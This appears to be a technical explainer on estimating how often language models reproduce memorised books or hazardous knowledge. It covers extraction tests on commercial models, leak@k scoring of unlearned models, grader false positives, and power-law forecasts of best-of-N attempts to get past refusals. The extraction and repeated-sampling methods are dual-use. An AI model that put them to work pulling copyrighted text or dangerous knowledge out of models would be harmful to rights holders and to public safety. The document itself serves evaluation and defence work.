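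### Beam search with the decoding rule built in

Beam search is an old method for finding probable texts. Instead of committing to one token at each step, as greedy decoding does, it keeps a list of the most probable beginnings, called the beam. Cooper and colleagues adapted it to top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and a beam of 20. Their method, decoding-constrained beam search, works as follows:

1. Expand. The program extends every beginning in the beam by each of the 40 tokens that top-k allows, which gives up to 800 candidates.
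2. Score. It multiplies the probability of each beginning by the probability of its new token, after the rescaling that top-k requires.
3. Prune. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates and discards the others, then goes back to expanding until the continuations are one token short of full length.
4. Sum. After the last expansion, it keeps all the candidates, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within the allowed distance of the target.

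Ordinary beam search uses the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. When the search also applies the decoding rule, each continuation's score is exactly the probability that a user sampling under that rule would get it.

The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the true $q_\varepsilon$. Each attempt produces only one continuation, so the probabilities of different continuations can be added without double counting, and any close variant that the search missed could only increase the total. The calculation involves no randomness, so a second run would give the same number.

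For a memorised passage, the lower bound is unlikely to be too low to be useful, because the search has few chances to miss a probable continuation. Any token other than the most likely one has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would push a continuation's probability below 0.001. A 50-token continuation that reaches 0.001 must therefore use the most likely token in at least 41 places. Such continuations tend to rank near the top of the list, so the search tends to keep them when it prunes, although this isn't certain.

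The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, since the program carries 20 beginnings through the model. For one *Gatsby* passage in Llama 2 7B, the search gave a bound of about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Drawing only 20 samples produced no match.

### What exact matching leaves out

For another passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 0.143 probability of producing the exact text. Greedy decoding failed the exact test because it produced a slightly different continuation, which had a probability of 0.148. Another close variant had a probability of 0.067. These three continuations add up to 0.358, and the full search, which allowed up to five edits, raised the lower bound on the probability of producing the passage or a close variant to 0.716. A 95% chance of getting the exact wording would take 20 attempts, but three are enough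 if close variants count.

Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001:

| Method | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Greedy decoding with small edits allowed found slightly more passages than calculating the exact probabilities did. Much of what the usual test misses here is therefore due to its strict grading rather than to greedy decoding. The rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training, so the looser matching wasn't just counting chance resemblances.

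In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 windows of *The Great Gatsby* reached the threshold only when close variants were counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text could not appear under top-k sampling. The differences were often trivial. In one case, the two texts differed only by a space after a dash. A test for the exact wording would have recorded this passage as absent, although its close variants had a combined probability of 0.777.

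The method works less well when the probability is spread over many wordings. Suppose 10,000 acceptable continuations each have a probability of one in a million. A user would get one of them in 1% of attempts, but the search returns at most 800 continuations, so its bound could not exceed 0.08%. Hazardous knowledge has no fixed wording, so its probability may well be spread this way.

### Books from commercial models

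Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had no access to token probabilities, so they could only compare the models' output with the books. They counted words in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

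| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

This book was not typical. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. For one of the 13 books, the experiments recovered nothing from any model. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. A small share can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words.

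Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table doesn't rank the models. Its figures show how much text can be recovered, rather than how often that happens. The low figure for GPT-4.1 also partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, which, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the remaining chapters.

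The experiments also tested complete services, with the developers' safeguards in place. A developer could not have assumed that those safeguards would keep the model from reproducing the books. But the results don't show how often an ordinary question will produce a page of a novel.

### How often ordinary prompts bring text out

Extraction experiments measure what a model can reproduce when somebody tries to make it do so. Memorisation propensity is what the model tends to reproduce when nobody is trying. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both on the same three open models, none of which had chat training: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. The training data of all three is public, so they could search it for every passage that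 the models produced.

They compared prompts taken from the beginnings of training documents with four kinds of input that were not meant to draw out training text: everyday sentences, sentences from sources similar to the training data, a single common word, and no prompt at all. They drew 10,000 answers for each combination of model, training data and type of input, 200,000 in total. Since short phrases can match by chance, the most informative measure is how many answers contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

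| Input | Answers with a long match | Prompts with a long match in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Sentences close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Openings of training documents | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

Ordinary sentences led to long matches much less often than document openings did. Repeated sampling still mattered, since up to 7% of ordinary sentences produced a long match at least once in ten answers. For document openings, ten answers raised the figure by less than the formula would predict if every prompt had the same $q$. With $q$ at 9%, the formula predicts that 61% of prompts would produce at least one long match in ten answers, well above the highest figure observed. Some openings evidently lead to copying repeatedly, while others rarely or never do.

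To compare the two kinds of behaviour, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score. If $f_p$ is the rate of copying with inputs not meant to elicit it and $f_c$ the rate with document openings, the score is

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}.$$

A score of 0.5 means copying is equally common in both settings. For long matches, everyday sentences and sentences close to the training data scored between 0.035 and 0.22. OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.82, because 41.4% of its answers contained a long match, compared with 9.0% when it continued training documents. Comma and DFM Decoder also copied slightly more without a prompt, although DFM Decoder did so only from its Danish training data.

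Most of this unprompted copying was harmless boilerplate such as software licences, code and coding exercises. Repetition in the training data explains only part of it. Counting only passages that appeared once in that data, Comma still copied slightly more often without a prompt (6.6% of answers) than when prompted with document openings (5.1%).

Prompts designed to draw out training text produced less of it than no prompt at all, which is a problem for anyone who treats an extraction test as a worst case. When the prompt was the opening of a document, only 1.0–2.2% of answers contained that document's next 50 tokens. Most of the long matches came from other documents, and a test that looked only for the expected passage would have missed them.

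Propensity matters most where accidental leaks do harm, as with private data or copyrighted text. A person looking for dangerous knowledge will not stop at ordinary prompts, so a low propensity is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. Barmina and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show that a given document is safe. They tested no chat-trained models, and chat training may raise or lower the propensity.

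### Why a low probability does not show absence

A passage may have a high probability without being memorised, if it is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 that it can't have memorised, from articles dated after its training. With greedy decoding and targets of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. With targets of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

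This matters to a court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a book. It matters less for dangerous knowledge, because a correct answer does the same harm whether the model memorized it or derived it.

The comparison also shows how much memorised text an ordinary test can miss. For each of several books, Cooper and colleagues chose a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1 70B was trained. The threshold for the old book was the highest probability the model gave to any passage in the new one, excluding quotations from older texts. A passage in the old book with a higher probability is hard to explain as good guessing. The thresholds lay between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, so a passage could show clear signs of memorisation and still be far too improbable to appear in any test.

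By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Counting close variants raises this to 18.7%. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ per attempt would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

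A user who can only repeat the same prompt has practically no chance of getting such a passage. An evaluator can say so with confidence because the single pass gives the true $q$, rather than an estimate, for an exact passage, one prompt and one decoding rule. The result does not carry over to a reworded version of the content or to another prompt, which may make the same passage much more likely. Cooper and colleagues make no claim about passages below their threshold, because the model may have memorised them in a way that their prompt did not bring out.

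Beam search leaves even more uncertainty, because it gives only a lower bound on the probability. A bound of 0.7 means that the passage comes out in at least seven of ten attempts on average. A bound of zero may mean that the model never produces the passage, or that the search discarded every close variant before the end. One version of the search also computes an upper bound by adding the probability of discarded beginnings that could still have led to a close match. But Cooper and colleagues found that this bound was often too loose to be very useful, and even a tight one would hold only for the prompt, decoding rule and passage tested.

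## Repeated sampling when many answers would count

Because hazardous knowledge has no fixed wording, a grader has to score each sampled answer, for instance from 0 if it contains none of the target content to 1 if it contains all of it. Leak@k, the measure with which Reisizadeh and colleagues compared decoding settings, is the score that a user can expect from the most revealing of $k$ answers:

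$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big].$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, and $k$ is the number of attempts the user makes (unrelated to top-k). If the grader labels each answer only as a leak or not a leak, leak@k for one question is the chance of at least one leak, $1-(1-q)^k$, as it was for a known passage. But the evaluator now has to estimate that chance from samples.

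### Estimating leak@k from a sample

Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ answers and $c$ of them leak. Putting the share $c/n$ into the formula in place of $q$ gives a result that is too low on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain at least one leak:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Five answers, for example, form ten pairs. If two of the five leak, three pairs contain no leak, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.7. (Putting 2/5 into the formula would have given 0.64.)

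For graded scores, the estimate is the highest score in each group, averaged over all groups. If the five answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the highest score is 1 in four pairs, 0.5 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, which averages to 0.59. The program doesn't have to go through the groups one by one. Once it has sorted the scores from $s_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $s_{(n)}$, the highest, the average is

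$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} s_{(j)} \binom{j-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This estimate is unbiased (correct on average) because any $k$ independent answers are what a user with $k$ attempts would see. Drawing only $k$ answers and taking the highest score would also be unbiased, but would have a larger random error because it uses just one group of $k$ answers.

The error for a single question can still be large. Reisizadeh and colleagues calculated leak@k up to $k = 128$ from their 200 answers per question. If one of the 200 answers leaks, a random group of 128 includes it with probability 128/200, so that one answer raises the estimate from zero to 0.64. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the result much steadier. When the researchers repeated the whole test 25 times on one model, leak@128 had a standard deviation below 0.007.

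### Unlearned models after 128 attempts

TOFU, the benchmark on invented authors, has 4,000 questions about 200 people who exist only in text that GPT-4 wrote, so a model can learn about them only by training on this text. Reisizadeh and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, that had learned about all 200 authors, and used several unlearning methods to try to remove what it had learned about 20 of them. They then asked each resulting model the 400 questions about those 20. To check whether each answer contained the right information, they used a second model that tests whether one sentence implies another. Counting shared words would have been less reliable. When one model gave an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction, a word-overlap measure scored the answer 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence matched.

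One of the methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises the model for giving an unwanted answer more probability than the original model did. With plain sampling (temperature and top-p of 1), leak@k for the NPO model rose from 0.206 for one answer to 0.745 for 128. If $q$ had been 0.206 for every question, the score for 128 answers would have been close to 1, so here too some questions leaked often and others hardly ever.

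Reisizadeh and colleagues also used repeated sampling to improve the unlearning itself. In each of three rounds, their method, RULE, draws 20 answers to each question, adds any leaking answers to the material the model has to unlearn, and trains the model again. They combined it with GradDiff, which raises the model's error on unwanted text while lowering it on text worth keeping. The resulting model scored 0.001 for one answer and 0.041 for 128, whereas GradDiff alone reached 0.835. The model trained with both methods also answered questions about the other 180 authors slightly better than the original model did.

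RULE was less successful on MUSE-News, the benchmark on news articles, where the score is the share of the reference answer's keywords that appear in the response. An NPO model's score rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for 128. With RULE, this time combined with NPO, the score still rose from 0.15 to 0.68, the lowest final score among the methods compared.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. They used two copies of Zephyr-7B, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a random direction. In one version of the test, the model chose among four options. In the other, it answered freely without seeing the options, and a judge model rated how much relevant knowledge the answer revealed. In both versions, the RMU model leaked more under plain sampling as the number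 of answers grew. The NPO model stayed at 26% in the multiple-choice version, whatever the decoding settings and number of answers, and leaked nothing in its free-text answers.

The NPO model's answers make this result look less like a success. The model often wrote gibberish, with strings of placeholder characters in place of words, and one answer turned into a request for a review of a kitchen appliance. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model preferred it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model and 12.4% for the original. They call this over-forgetting. For an evaluator, gibberish is closer to a refusal than to a wrong answer, because it gives little evidence about what the model knows.

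The models may still hold some of the knowledge. In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to turn a model's internal activations into text. On WMDP, these decoders recovered substantial content from models whose own output scored almost zero, including the NPO model. But each decoder was trained on 80% of the questions and answers before being tested on the rest. The comparison also did not include a model that had never had the knowledge, so some of the decoders' output may have been good guesses.

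### Upper limits on the next answer

Leak@k is an estimate and comes without a margin of error. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had earlier proposed a more cautious measure, an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. For a grader that decides only between leak and no leak, they use the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard formula from 1934. At 95% confidence, it is the largest $q$ for which a result with so few leaks would still have a probability of at least 5%. If none of $n$ answers leaks, that condition is $(1-q)^n \ge 0.05$, and the limit is

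$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten clean answers give a limit of 26%, and 1,024 give 0.29%.

Graded scores need a different formula, which gives an upper limit on the chance that an answer reveals more than some share $x$ of the content. It adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share of such answers, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With $n = 1{,}024$ answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. So even if no answer reveals more than half of the content, the limit is 3.8%, about thirteen times the limit for a yes-or-no grader. The margin is wider because the guarantee holds for every $x$ at once. An evaluator who chooses one threshold before the test can treat it as a yes-or-no question and use the tighter formula.

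Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the upper limit on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions, though the true chance may be lower.

Scholten and colleagues put an upper limit, with a stated confidence level, on the chance that one further answer to a question contains a leak. Leak@k describes the best of many answers, usually averaged over questions, without a confidence level. An evaluator can use both measures together. If 200 answers to a question contain no leak, the estimate of leak@128 is zero, but $q$ could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a user with 128 attempts would have an 85% chance of getting a leak. Even after 1,024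 clean answers, that chance could be as high as 31%. A zero for a single question therefore means little without the upper limit.

Scholten and colleagues also suggested a training penalty to make the model vary its answers less on the topics it should forget. They found that this reduced leakage considerably, particularly when the temperature also dropped automatically whenever the model was confident. But less variety helps only if the remaining answer is harmless. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the penalty to NPO, leak@128 on TOFU was 0.764, slightly worse than for NPO alone.

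Both measures apply to one choice of decoding settings at a time and to fixed prompts, a limitation that Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. *STaR* (2026), on unlearning in reasoning models, proposes a score for the worst leakage over a range of decoding strategies. Both measures also treat every answer graded correct as a leak, even if the model guessed or the grader made a mistake.

### A model that never learned the answers

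On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues included a control model that shows what guessing alone achieves. It was trained without the 20 authors that the other models had to forget, so it had no knowledge of those authors to leak, yet its score rose from 0.169 for one answer to 0.622 for 128. The table compares the control with the original model and some of the unlearned ones, including BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that gives forgetting and retention different priorities, and LoUK, another unlearning method.

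| Model | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, never saw the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Many TOFU questions can be answered by guessing. Literary genres are limited in number, so a model that gets 128 attempts to name one will probably name the right one. Some of the control's score may also come from grader mistakes, which the figures don't separate from correct guesses. One MUSE-News question asked for the new number of bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The control for that benchmark, which had not trained on the articles to be forgotten, produced the right number, 669, within 64 attempts.

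A model without the knowledge would also have reached most of NPO's 0.745, so only the remaining 0.12 or so points to knowledge that survived unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from the rising scores that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The control supports this conclusion for NPO, though the failure is much smaller than the raw score suggests. It doesn't support the conclusion for BLUR-NPO, which scored below the control at every $k$.

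The gap between a model and a control can shrink as more answers are sampled. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.119 above the control with one answer, 0.283 above it with the best of 32, and 0.264 above it with the best of 128. As the number of answers, $k$, grows, both scores approach 1, so the gap must eventually close. A very large $k$ may suit an evaluator who wants to imitate a persistent user, but a moderate $k$ is better for testing whether a model's score reflects more than guessing.

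A score below the control suggests that a model is avoiding right answers, rather than that it has forgotten them especially thoroughly. A model with no information about the 20 authors would score about 0.622 after 128 attempts. RULE-GradDiff scores 0.041, so it must be avoiding even answers it could have guessed, which fits RULE's practice of training the model against any answer that happens to be right. That may be what a developer wants from a hosted service, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because avoiding the right answer so consistently requires some trace of what it is. In a multiple-choice test, a user might even find the answer by noticing which option the model never picks. Unlearning can leave other traces too. According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), a classifier can recognise unlearned models from their responses, and for NPO it still does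 so reliably when another model has paraphrased the text.

Scores of this kind are hard to interpret without a control, and the follow-up by Reisizadeh and colleagues compares methods on TOFU without one. A new method called PARS reduced leak@64 from 84.3% to 73.7%, while the RMU model reached 96.7%, more than before unlearning. In the earlier study, which used the same base model, the control reached 56.5% at 64 answers. If this figure carries over, the PARS model retained a good deal of the knowledge it was meant to lose, and its score fell less than half as far as it would have with full forgetting.

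A control can also check the test itself. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures whether an outsider can tell from a model's answers which questions concerned the removed authors. For a model that was not trained on those authors, the measure should be no better than chance, and the result was consistent with 50% at all three model sizes. If a test does find "knowledge" in a model that has none, the evaluator can at least subtract that baseline.

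Developers of large models will rarely have such a control, because it would mean training a second model on everything except the hazardous material. As a cruder substitute, an evaluator can write questions of the same form about invented facts, or grade each answer against the reference answer to a different question, and see how often the model appears to be right. Both methods give only a rough baseline, because a hazardous fact may be easier or harder to guess than an invented one.

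### Guessing among four options

Multiple-choice questions make the guessing problem worse. A random guesser is right a quarter of the time, and in eight tries it picks the right letter at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90.$$

With sixteen tries the figure is 99%. A model that knows nothing and answers at random would therefore be expected to have a leak@8 of 90% on WMDP. The rise that Reisizadeh and colleagues found for RMU in the multiple-choice version could come entirely from the model spreading its choices over the four letters. The rise in the free-text version is better evidence because the model had no options to choose from, but that version also lacks a control.

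The score for NPO stayed flat at 26%. If the model had been guessing afresh each time, its score would have climbed towards 100%. It must therefore have picked the same letter for a given question practically every time, and about a quarter of those letters happened to be right. The result is evidence of how rigid the model's choices were, but we can infer very little from it about the model's knowledge of biology.

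Free-text questions with many possible wrong answers are therefore much better for repeated sampling than multiple-choice ones. If the chance of guessing the answer to a question is one in a million, a correct answer among 1,000 samples is strong evidence of knowledge. The evaluator should still consider what a user would gain, because someone who receives 128 different answers, one of them correct, has learned little unless they can tell which one it is. Running a software exploit may be enough to check it, but checking a step in a laboratory procedure may take expertise or weeks of work, and leak@k then overstates the help that the model gives. Reporting how often the correct answer appears compared with the most common wrong one is a useful addition to leak@k.

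### Mistakes by the grader

Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$. The chance that it flags at least one of $n$ harmless answers is $1-(1-f)^n$, which has the same form as the chance of a real leak. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1%, this chance is 63% for 1,000 answers. With the same grader, a model that never leaks anything would have a measured leak@128 of about 0.12.

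Drawing more answers doesn't make a flagged answer more likely to be right. If a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and the grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 as correct, only about 9% of the flagged answers will be right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same problem in programs that generate solutions until one passes an automatic check. The checker's false positives limit accuracy, however much computation is used. The same limit applies to a malicious user who relies on an imperfect checker.

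The errors also tend to be most common on hard questions, where they matter most. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading at every number of samples, and a higher share of false positives on harder benchmarks. If the same is true of hazardous questions, a grader will make more mistakes on the ones the model can't really answer.

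Graders of harmful content can be wrong far more often than the 0.1% in this example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels for answers by four open models to harmful requests. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, automatic judges were right only slightly more often than chance. As a result, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request seemed to be the most successful at getting harmful answers from one of the models, but it was the least successful after a correction for false positives.

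These figures do not carry over directly to tests of knowledge. The people labelling the answers saw only those that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the many easy cases, such as plain refusals. They also rated whether the model complied with the request, so an answer could count even if its instructions would have failed in practice. A test for dangerous knowledge needs a grader that can tell correct answers from plausible nonsense, and a grader that recognises compliance well may not be able to do that.

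Adding judges isn't a reliable fix. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that extra judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if they share blind spots. It also recommends remeasuring a grader's errors whenever the model under test changes, because stronger models produce more wrong answers that get past a fixed check.

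Having subject experts read the flagged answers does help, and the workload is manageable. In a test with 400 questions and 1,000 answers to each, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 400 of the 400,000 answers, few enough for reviewers to read along with the real leaks. They should check several flagged answers per question, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, because the first may be a false alarm and a later one real. A confirmed answer may still be a lucky guess, so the evaluator needs the control even when the human grading is perfect.

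Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal correct ones that the grader missed. Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers is not enough either. If reviewers read 300 of them and find none correct, up to 1% of the unflagged answers could still be correct at 95% confidence, far above the rates such a test is meant to detect. A more efficient check is to give the grader correct answers in many different wordings and count how many it flags. If it misses half of them, the model will seem to leak half as often as it does, and the evaluator will need twice as many samples to have the same chance of catching a leak.

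## Predicting thousands of attempts from a small test

Users can make far more attempts than any test can include. A person with a script can ask the same question thousands of times, and the public sends language models billions of queries a day. An evaluator who has collected a few hundred answers per question therefore has to estimate what thousands more would contain.

### After a test without hits

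If none of the $n$ answers to a question contains the target content, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that a single answer contains it is $q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Once $n$ exceeds a few dozen, this limit is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To see what this means for a user with $N$ attempts, put the highest possible $q$ into the formula for at least one success:

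$$1 - (1-q_{\max})^N = 1 - 0.05^{N/n}.$$

Only the ratio of $N$ to $n$ matters. If the user makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the chance of a hit could still be as high as 95%. To bring the limit below one half, the evaluator needs

$$n > N \, \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.5} \approx 4.32\,N,$$

which is about 4,300 clean answers for a user with 1,000 attempts. Stronger claims take many more:

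| Claim about 1,000 attempts at one question | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| Chance of a hit below 50% | about 4,300 |
| Chance of a hit below 10% | about 28,400 |
| Chance of a hit below 1% | about 298,000 |

These limits describe the worst case that fits the data, so they aren't forecasts. A forecast also needs an assumption about how plausible each value of $q$ was before the test. If every value between 0 and 1 was equally plausible, then after 1,000 clean answers the chance of a hit in the next 1,000 is about one half, compared with the worst-case limit of 95%.

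To make a claim about a whole set of questions, the evaluator needs more answers to each one. If 400 questions all had a $q$ exactly at the 95% limit, about 20 of them would still produce no hits. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for all 400 at once, the evaluator can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/400, which triples the number of answers per question from about 4,300 to about 13,000.

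Evaluators who have the model's weights can sometimes manage with fewer answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful content more often, and correct for the alteration afterwards. Each hit $x$ counts with the weight

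$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr_{\text{original}}(x)}{\Pr_{\text{altered}}(x)},$$

and the estimate of $q$ is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers. If harmful answers appear in one of ten outputs from the altered model and are each a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimate is one in 10,000. On sets of harmful requests, these estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a $q$ of around one in 10,000.

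The method depends on the altered model giving the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the altered model rarely gives one kind, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues altered their models to comply more often, which helps when harmful answers are rare because the model usually refuses. If a model already complies but rarely answers correctly, this change won't make correct answers common enough to count.

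### Why an average misleads

Pooling the answers to all questions gives the evaluator a bigger sample for estimating the average $q$. With 100 answers to each of 100 questions, for example, 100 hits among the 10,000 answers give an estimate of 1%. But this average doesn't determine how many questions a persistent user could get answered.

Suppose every question has a $q$ of 0.01. The chance of at least one hit in 100 attempts is then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so a user who makes 100 attempts at each question gets about 63 of the 100 questions answered. Now suppose one question has a $q$ of 1 and the other 99 have a $q$ of 0. The average is still 1%, but the user gets only one question answered, on the first attempt, and further attempts add nothing.

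Real models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training, and compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose as follows:

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
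| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples. An automatic judge graded all these answers, so part of the rise may come from false positives. Still, the differences between the models are too large to predict from the greedy answers alone, and the evaluator also needs to know how $q$ varies between questions.

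### A power law from unequal questions

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER, which assumes that the $q$ of each question is a random draw from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the density

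$$f(q) = \frac{q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, so many questions have a very small $q$.

The share of questions that remain unanswered after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-q)^N$ over all questions. Multiplying the density by $(1-q)^N$ only changes the exponent of $(1-q)$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$, so the integral has the same form as the constant $B$:

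$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^N f(q)\,dq = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When $N$ is large, the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$\text{share unanswered} \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

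This is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For any single question, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The average falls more slowly because most questions still unanswered after $N$ attempts have $q$ below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of questions with $q$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$, so the share below $1/N$ is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

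The next table compares the two sets of questions from the earlier example with a third, in which $q$ follows a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$. All three have a mean $q$ of 1%.

| Attempts per question | Every $q$ is 0.01 | One $q$ is 1, the rest 0 | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1% | 37% |

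The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much each additional attempt gains. With an $\alpha$ of 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of unanswered questions. With an $\alpha$ of 0.15, the lowest value that Feng and colleagues found, halving it takes about 100 times as many attempts. (In one passage they write that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.)

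Researchers noticed the power law before they could explain it. According to Feng and colleagues, John Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts to get past a model's refusals. Once the success rate is close to one, its negative logarithm almost equals the share of failures, so this is the same law. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived a power law from a Beta distribution for coding and mathematics tasks, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that the exponent is $\alpha$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that any distribution whose density behaves like a power of $q$ near zero, not just the Beta distribution, leads to a power law in the number of attempts.

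### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To use the law, an evaluator has to estimate $\alpha$ from a small test. SABER chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of hits most probable. It then starts from the share of questions that the test left unanswered after $n$ attempts each, written $U_n$, and extends it along the power law:

$$U_N = U_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

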